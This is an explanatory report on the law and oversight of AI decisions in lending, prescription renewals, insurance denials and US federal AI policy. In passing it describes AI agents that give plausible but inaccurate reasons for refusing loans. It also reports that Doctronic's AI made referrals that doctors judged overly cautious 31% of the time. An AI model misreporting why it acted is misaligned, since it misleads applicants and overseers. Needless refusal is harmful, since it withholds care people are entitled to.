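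The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation. The bank would have to give one but could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

A credit agency therefore may not produce such scores automatically unless one of the exceptions applies. SCHUFA's strongest basis for an exception was a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR.

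Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at one lender and only a piece of evidence at another. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score is almost certainly the decision. If another refuses 60 after its staff have read the applications, it is much less clear whether the score is the decision, and the Court did not set a percentage for telling the two apart.

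A lender can easily calculate this figure, but a high one could mean either that loan officers are following the score or that they are independently reaching the same conclusion because the score is accurate. The lender could find out which by having officers decide some applications before they see the score. If they then approve many more of the low scorers, they had mostly been following the score.

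Replacing the score with words would probably not help, because an AI agent that ends its summary of an application with "high risk, recommend refusal" gives the officer much the same information as a low score.

### What the applicant can ask to know

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it showed her was very good. The agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

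In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so sending the customer the algorithm or a description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data. For example, a lender could write, "We would have approved this loan if you had lived at your address for two years instead of five months."

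If the agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled that national law may not, as a general rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The words "actually applied" will be awkward for lenders whose agents run on language models, because an agent asked why it refused a loan will write a plausible reason that may have had little effect on the outcome. A lender should test the reason by changing that detail in the application. If the agent cites the applicant's short time at one address, staff can change five months to two years and run the application again several times. If the agent still refuses the loan, its explanation was wrong.

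### The British right of challenge

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

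A British lender can therefore let software refuse loans without relying on one of the three EU exceptions. It has to tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, other than "recognised legitimate interest", a set of purposes the law has approved in advance as being in the public interest.

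Tighter conditions apply if the decision relies even partly on specially protected data. A lender could easily overlook this, because bank statements can show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union, and an agent that reads every line may take them into account. The lender could have its software remove payees' names before the agent sees the statement, leaving only amounts and broad categories such as rent.

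All these rules apply only where there is no meaningful human involvement. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, the ICO expects a person to review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data and be free to change the result. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand how the system works and where it goes wrong. The firm must ensure this happens for every applicant and should keep a record of it.

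Designing the system or typing in the applicant's details does not count as human involvement in its decisions. Random spot checks help a firm find faults in its agent, but they are not enough either, because some applicants get no check at all. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO regards these decisions as solely automated.

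The ICO will use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) notes that the ICO was still working on the code in August.

The ICO's separate recruitment guidance, *Meaningful human involvement*, lets employers choose between involving a person properly and automating the decision with safeguards. Lenders have the same choice, and automating with safeguards takes much less staff time. For example, a lender might receive 1,000 applications a day and use software that refuses 300 of them, 30 wrongly. At ten minutes each, reviewing every application would take about 167 hours a day. Reviewing only contested refusals would take five hours if one in ten refused applicants complained.

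But people who deserved the loan may be no more likely to complain than other refused applicants, in which case only three of the 30 would have their refusals reviewed. If staff reviewed all 300 refusals before sending them, it would take 50 hours and all 30 would be reconsidered. This seems a reasonable use of staff time for a lender that also has to satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority that it treats customers well.

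### Earnest's model and its overrides

Both versions of the GDPR treat a person who can change the result as a protection for the applicant, but the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, saw that power as part of the problem. On 10 July 2025 she announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its models and its staff (Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)). Earnest denied breaking any law, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The details below come from the settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

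Earnest's software scored each applicant and used the score to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen, so it was far simpler than an AI agent. Until September 2017, one factor was the cohort default rate, the average loan default rate for a particular university or college. Two graduates with the same salary and debts could get different scores because of where they had studied. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

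Earnest also had "knockout rules", which refused people before the full application. Until June 2023, one of them rejected anyone who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, without considering whether they could repay. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a rule like this might not count as an automated decision, because the software only applies a rule that a person has set. It still shuts people out, so a lender should test its fixed rules for discrimination as well as its models.

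On paper, only a senior credit officer or the credit committee could approve an exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 ordinary underwriters could in fact override it on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them, and Earnest had no established way of recording their decisions. An underwriter could give somebody at a top law firm a better rate than the score justified. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

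These decisions may also have continued to affect lending after the discretion that produced them ended. According to the attorney general, Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. A company that trains an agent on its staff's past decisions could do the same without noticing.

Earnest's experience makes the override rate a less reliable sign of careful review. Suppose the model would refuse 100 applicants from each of two universities, and underwriters approve 20 from the first and four from the second. If the two groups have similar finances, the underwriters are favouring the first university, even though their overall override rate of 12% looks like independent judgment. The lender can see this only if it records each override with a reason and compares the groups.

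The settlement required Earnest to build much of what it had allegedly lacked:

- **Oversight.** A team with a named chair is responsible for the models, and employees can report suspected bias to it without repercussions.
- **Testing.** Earnest must test its models and knockout rules for unfair effects every year, and also after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff.
- **Records.** It must keep an inventory of its models, including the data used to train them and the dates they were in use. It must document lending decisions by software and by people, and keep those records for four years.
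- **Limits.** It may no longer use the cohort default rate or a school's rank, or reject applicants automatically for lacking a green card. It may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.
- **Reporting.** After reviewing its compliance and correcting any problems, it must report to the attorney general, then send further reports annually for three years.

Other lenders could adopt most of this list without waiting for an investigation, but they should be wary of relying on written policies alone. Earnest's policy already required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, yet the attorney general alleged that the officer never received a written certificate. Software that blocked each new criterion until the compliance officer approved it would have worked better.

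### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The attorney general also objected to what Earnest told the people it refused. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to give specific reasons for an adverse credit decision, with the refusal or when the applicant asks for them. This duty applies whether a person or software refused the loan, while European and British duties on automated decisions depend on how much a person was involved.

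When Earnest's employees manually refused an applicant, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out education factors that the models used, such as the cohort default rate. If the true reason was missing, employees picked another one. An applicant who had lost points for attending a particular college could have received a letter giving a different reason, and might have tried to fix the wrong problem.

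Earnest later used a model to generate its reasons for refusing applicants. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the lending model. The settlement requires Earnest to use models that people can interpret and to have a way to check that every reason it sends is accurate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. The CFPB (2023) added that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors" behind the decision. In May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the regulator read the law, but they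 still have to give reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires it, and only Congress can repeal that act.

A bigger change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB finalised amendments to Regulation B, the detailed rules under ECOA. They took effect on 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. The most important for lending models is that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, the kind of unintended discrimination that Mobley alleges against Workday. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact and now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

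It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators.

Today, a lender that scored applicants by their college's default rate would face less risk of action by the federal regulator, provided it did not intend to discriminate. But a refused applicant would still be entitled to learn that the college was a main reason.

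States can still act under their own laws. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the Earnest settlement among several state actions that followed the federal retreat. Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection act, although it used breaches of ECOA to support some claims. Disparate impact claims would now be harder to base on ECOA, so a state would have to rely more on its own law for them. A state could still bring claims about inaccurate reasons in the same way, because they do not depend on disparate impact.

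### One car loan, three designs

A delivery driver applies to a bank for a car loan of 8,000, in euros, pounds or dollars. She earns enough to repay it but has moved house four times in three years. The bank could give its agent any of three roles, and these are the main duties that would follow from data protection law in Europe and from ECOA in the United States:

| What the agent does | EU | UK | US |
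|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers documents; a loan officer decides | General GDPR duties, but not Article 22 | General data protection duties, but not Articles 22A to 22D | Specific reasons if the officer refuses |
| Scores the application; a loan officer decides | Article 22 too, if the officer draws strongly on the score | Articles 22A to 22D too, unless the officer's involvement is meaningful | Specific reasons, including the factors that lowered the score |
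| Refuses the application | Only under contract, law or explicit consent, with an explanation and a right to human intervention | Allowed with safeguards; tighter conditions for specially protected data | Allowed, with specific reasons |

In the first design, the agent collects her payslips and bank statements and notes what is missing, much as OCBC's agents prepare memos for staff. The officer reads the documents, sees the four addresses and can ask about them, since she may have moved for work. The agent should be able to ask for documents but not to close an application it considers incomplete. If it ended the application because it could not read a blurred payslip, the driver would get no loan even though no person had made a decision.

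The second design is the hardest to classify. Say the agent gives her 41 out of 100, mostly because of the moves, and the bank normally lends at 50 or above. If the officer calls her, learns about the job and approves the loan, a person has clearly made the decision. If the officer has two minutes per file and refuses nearly everyone below 50, the process fails the British test, and in the EU the score probably counts as the decision. SCHUFA concerned a score from another company, but a bank that produces its own score has less excuse, since it knows how the score works and can explain it. In the United States, "your score was too low" is not a sufficient reason, so the bank would have to include the frequent moves in its stated reasons.

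In the third design, the agent sends the refusal at 2 a.m. A German bank would need to show that one of the exceptions applies, and the driver could demand that a person review the decision. A British bank could let the agent send the refusal, as long as it told her about the decision and gave her a real way to challenge it. An American bank could do so too, but if the refusal left out the specific reasons, the bank would have to tell her she could ask for them.

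A bank that wants faster decisions could let the agent approve clear cases on its own and send every likely refusal to an officer. This protects the applicants with the most to lose and gives the officer fewer files to read. It works properly only if all approved applicants pay the same rate. Earnest's scores also set the interest rate, and an agent that approves the driver at 19% when she qualified for 9% still harms her. The bank should therefore also send an officer any application for which the agent proposes a rate above the standard one.

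## Healthcare: prescription renewals in Utah and insurance denials

Having a person review every likely refusal works for car loans, because applicants are usually hurt by wrong refusals. In medicine, a wrong approval can also injure someone. Utah is letting AI approve prescription renewals, while the main American rules on AI in health insurance restrict refusals.

### What Utah lets Doctronic's AI do

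Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules to let a company test a product under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement to do this for Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, calling it the first in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

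Utah lets Doctronic's system renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but the system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. These terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The permission lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

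The AI may renew prescriptions only for drugs on a list of 192. The list covers common treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the exclusions: controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

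A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name and the drug, then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a newer prescription.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
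4. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

A case should go to a doctor if the database lists a different dose, answers conflict or there are signs of a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

If the software can't read the label or match the name at the second step, it tells the patient it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. The agreement doesn't require a doctor to review these cases, so someone with a torn label could go without a renewal even though no person decided to refuse it.

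The state also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. So in the later phases, a prescription can name a doctor who never considered it.

### A permission that widens in three phases

The agreement reduces the doctors' role as the number of patients grows:

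| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before starting the next, so reaching 250 patients isn't enough by itself.

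Other organisations could copy this design when trying out an agent, removing approval checkpoints only as evidence accumulates. The order of the phases is sensible because reviewing every renewal afterwards still reveals errors that a small sample would miss. But in phase 2, the patient may have taken the first pills before the review happens.

One weakness is that the count covers patients rather than drugs. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients averages little more than one per drug. If one patient in 500 asks for a particular heart drug, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 does, and an 8% chance that none of the first 1,250 does. Doctronic's AI could then begin renewing the drug with only occasional checks before any doctor had seen how it handles such a request. Counting separately for each class of drug would fix this. Rarely used drugs would stay in phase 1 for a long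 time, but that seems right, since nobody would yet know much about how the AI handles them.

The agreement also lists measures of success, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. The state was more specific in a sister pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

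The Doctronic agreement also does not narrow the agent's permission automatically when results get worse. The office can modify or cancel the pilot, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to act first. A company writing a staged policy could add a rule that returns the agent to full review after any serious injury, or if how often it agrees with reviewers falls below a set figure.

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of requests its AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. The company must include a random sample of cases with personal details removed, and must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of.

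### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months of results, released in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

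The 97% rate is less reassuring than it looks. Counting a case as correct when either doctor approves can only raise the rate, because a second doctor's doubts about a renewal the first approved don't count against it. Doctronic also used its own doctors as reviewers, and the sample was small. On 250 requests, Legion's standard would allow at most four disagreements, while a 91% rate would mean about 22, though the two pilots may calculate agreement differently.

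When the AI referred a case for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was right 69% of the time and overly cautious the other 31%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, presents this caution as a good thing. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the earlier reviews will be weaker evidence, because they tested a more cautious version. Doctronic should repeat at least part of phase 1 after that change.

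After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office believes the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

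Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, so a doctor had approved every renewal. The absence of serious incidents is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctors together, and gives very little evidence of how the AI performs unsupervised.

### What doctors objected to and what the state changed

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by a physician put patients at risk. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. In their letter, they complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill is a new clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new interactions, and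 that without these checks patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Doctors were reviewing every renewal, so in its view the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It invited the board to help review the data and reminded members their role was advisory. Phase 3 would begin only if the AI proved safe in the first two phases, and clinicians would then check random samples. The doctors' reviews answer the objection to phase 1 fairly well, but sampling in phase 3 would not give every refill the fresh clinical decision the board wanted.

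The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, objected to phase 3 in June. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to operate independently, and that automation bias may lead doctors to trust the AI too much. Before the AI renews any prescription on its own, the college wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems or wrongly refuses refills.

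The state had a stronger argument about how doctors work in practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its May memorandum that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. AI renewals should therefore be compared with the hurried renewal many patients get now. Delayed renewals can also harm patients. The office cited estimates that patients' failure to take their medicines contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

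The same document acknowledges that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that a full medical record matters most for long-term illness. Doctronic's AI normally uses the prescription database, which shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not the patient's latest kidney test. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. Requiring this would have excluded many people, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

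The office defended the softer rule by saying that the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. This is not fully convincing, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the office itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

Its proposals for particular drugs are more convincing. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would initially get only 30 days' supply, see a doctor at about day 90, and need current laboratory results on file. Renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a recent blood test. The state's slides later reported that one drug had come off the list and that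 the process for certain others was clearer.

### Who pays if a renewal injures someone

The agreement does not require Doctronic to carry insurance, but the company must cover the state's losses from any claims, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic has told reporters that it holds a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, explains there that the courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because no one has brought a case.

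Doctronic, however, stated in its published terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the damages limit. According to the slides, the terms have since changed to clarify liability. A state that permits an AI to act as a prescriber would do better to settle liability before launch and to require the insurance in the agreement.

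Responsibility is also harder to trace because the patient's usual doctor gets no alert. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves patients to inform their doctors, though it sends its data to Surescripts. The federal Food and Drug Administration may still intervene, because it oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

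Mello warned that one permitted use of AI in medicine quickly leads to much larger ones. On 5 October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This pilot again has three stages of physician review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes other pilots, including one for physical therapy after childbirth. Acne is a cautious choice, but nine months earlier the state had cited the ban on new prescriptions as one of Doctronic's safeguards. Evidence about renewals doesn't transfer easily to first-time prescriptions, because in a renewal a clinician has already made the diagnosis and seen how the patient tolerates the drug.

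### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Doctronic's AI can refer a difficult case to a doctor. In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, the families allege that the software effectively determined decisions that people were supposed to make.

UnitedHealth is the largest American health insurer. Many of its older customers have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private company provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for people over 65. These plans may pay for nursing home care after a hospital stay. nH Predict, a prediction tool and not an AI agent, compares the patient with a database of earlier patients and estimates how long they will need that care.

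Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care before he died the next year. His estate and others sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement, knowing that patients won more than 90% of appeals against its denials.

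That figure isn't an error rate for the tool, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. Wrong denials could still be profitable when so few people appeal. If two patients in 1,000 appeal and both win, the insurer keeps the money it refused to pay for the other 998, including any it refused wrongly.

The allegation about staff matters most for a permission policy. In an investigation for the health news site STAT, *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients’ rehab care*, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers set a target for keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The complaint alleges that employees who deviated risked discipline or dismissal. A case manager under that target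 might have the formal power to extend a stay but rarely be able to use it.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and care providers plan what a patient will need. It also says its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's insurance plan.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, so the families can argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract if software made them. An insurer's description of its human reviewers can therefore become an enforceable promise. The ruling did not settle whether UnitedHealth had broken the contract,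 and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

### Rules that reserve denials for people

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. An AI tool used in these reviews must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about a group.

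Including delay was wise, because software that kept asking for another document could have the same effect as a refusal. The act allows insurers to let AI approve treatment, and it doesn't cover denials for other reasons, such as a lapsed policy.

The law would not have helped Lokken, who lived in Wisconsin, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans anyway. Federal rules require those plans to consider the individual patient and to have a suitably qualified health professional review any denial made on medical grounds.

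Medicare applies a similar rule in its own pilot for its traditional scheme, which historically required very little advance approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A doctor or hospital can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. The software may support an approval, but an appropriately licensed clinician must make any decision against payment. The provider can then resubmit the request any number of times.

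The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company may earn less if its clinicians overturn many proposed refusals. The clinician's licence ensures some competence but doesn't remove this financial pressure. Medicare could test whether clinicians really review the proposed refusals by publishing, for each company, how many refusals its software proposed, how many its clinicians reversed, and how many requests succeeded when the provider tried again.

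### Why AI may approve but only a person may deny

The case for this asymmetry in insurance is strong. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses some money on a scan that a doctor who examined the patient thought was worth doing. A wrong denial leaves a sick person to notice the mistake and fight it, which few do. The rule also leaves staff fewer cases to read, as in lending.

Letting AI approve requests but not refuse them works less well for prescriptions than for insurance. An insurer approves treatment a doctor has already chosen, but Doctronic's approval replaces the doctor's decision to continue a drug. A patient who has developed a bleeding ulcer and gets another 90 days of the blood thinner apixaban may die as a result. Refusing the renewal can also be dangerous, because stopping apixaban suddenly can lead to a stroke. A rule based only on whether the answer is yes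 or no can't protect this patient. The policy has to be based on which errors would injure someone and whether anybody else is likely to catch them, which is roughly the approach Utah takes with its extra questions about blood thinners.

The other limit is that a person can sign a decision without reviewing it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that matched tests with approved diagnoses, which Cigna defended as a way to speed up payment for routine, inexpensive tests. A licensed doctor had signed every denial, so the denials would have complied with a rule that required only a signature. Regulators can ask for the time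 spent on each case, which insurers' systems usually record, and treat a time of a few seconds as evidence that nobody reviewed the case.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Even doctors with enough time may follow a bad recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included judging its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases with diagnostic advice from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for 22 of the doctors, and the other 22 received advice without errors.

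Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 21.

The trial was small, and the doctors diagnosed patients on paper, with nobody at risk. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, but the finding, like that of the Washington hiring experiment, is about how people respond to bad advice. These doctors were free to disagree with the advice and had been warned in their training that they might need to.

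Doctronic's reviewers also judged renewals that the AI had already recommended. Deference to the AI may therefore explain some of their 91% agreement with it, and some of their agreement with each other. Utah's independent evaluators could test this by giving other doctors the same patients' answers without the AI's recommendation and comparing the decisions.

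## One policy for a whole organisation: the US federal government

The US federal government has a single policy that tells agencies how to decide for themselves what their AI may do. Agencies reported at least 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, so writing a contract for each, as Utah did for Doctronic, would hardly be practical. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued the policy on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually known as M-25-21.

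The memo replaced a 2024 version from the Biden administration. It covers AI with any degree of autonomy, so it applies to AI agents, though many federal uses are simpler tools. It excludes national security systems and software that only follows rules people wrote, even if that software rejects many benefit claims.

The policy was still in force on 27 August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, told agencies that M-25-21 overrides OPM's advice wherever they conflict. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added requirements for contracts to buy language models. An executive order in September 2026 told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but it did not change the legal definition of AI, according to Arnold & Porter.

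### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact under the memo if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government services
- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
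- strategic assets, including classified information

A use is high-impact only if it meets both halves of the test. Software that picks the canteen menu may be the only basis for the choice, but nobody's rights depend on it. A search tool that finds old files for an asylum officer contributes to a serious decision, but the officer may base the decision on the files rather than the search. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

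The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, moving robots that could injure someone, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, deciding on benefits, and hiring or dismissing federal staff. To exempt a use from the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why it does not meet the definition of high-impact. The list is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An official can exempt a listed use by arguing that the AI does not play that role, which is the same argument that keeps an unlisted use from counting as high-impact.

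### Seven required practices

An agency that runs high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. In the table, an invented agency uses a model to flag housing claims that may be fraudulent, and an officer can then stop the payments.

| Practice | What the memo requires | What the invented agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect real conditions, and a plan for the risks | Run the model on old claims that investigators have already resolved |
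| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights | Compare how often the model wrongly flags different groups |
| Monitoring | Continued tests and periodic human review | Recheck the error rate after the claim form changes |
| Trained operators | Regular training specific to the system | Teach officers which honest claims look suspicious |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the risk, with a fail-safe where practicable | Keep paying until an officer has investigated |
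| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Let claimants contest the decision before a different officer |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Ask officers to report bad flags |

If a vendor refuses to share its model, the agency must test it from outside, for example by sending it queries and examining the output. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. But the memo sets no maximum error rate, so the invented agency could complete all seven practices and still use a model that wrongly flags one honest claimant in ten, as long as the person accepting the risk signed the assessment.

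### Who classifies, who waives and who switches off

The memo assigns these judgements to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. Singapore's framework similarly leaves each organisation to judge its own residual risk. Under the memo, the chief AI officer keeps a central record of the classifications and can at any time reverse a finding that a use is not high-impact.

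Only the chief AI officer may waive a practice, and the officer may not delegate that power. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver applies to one system. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still justified.

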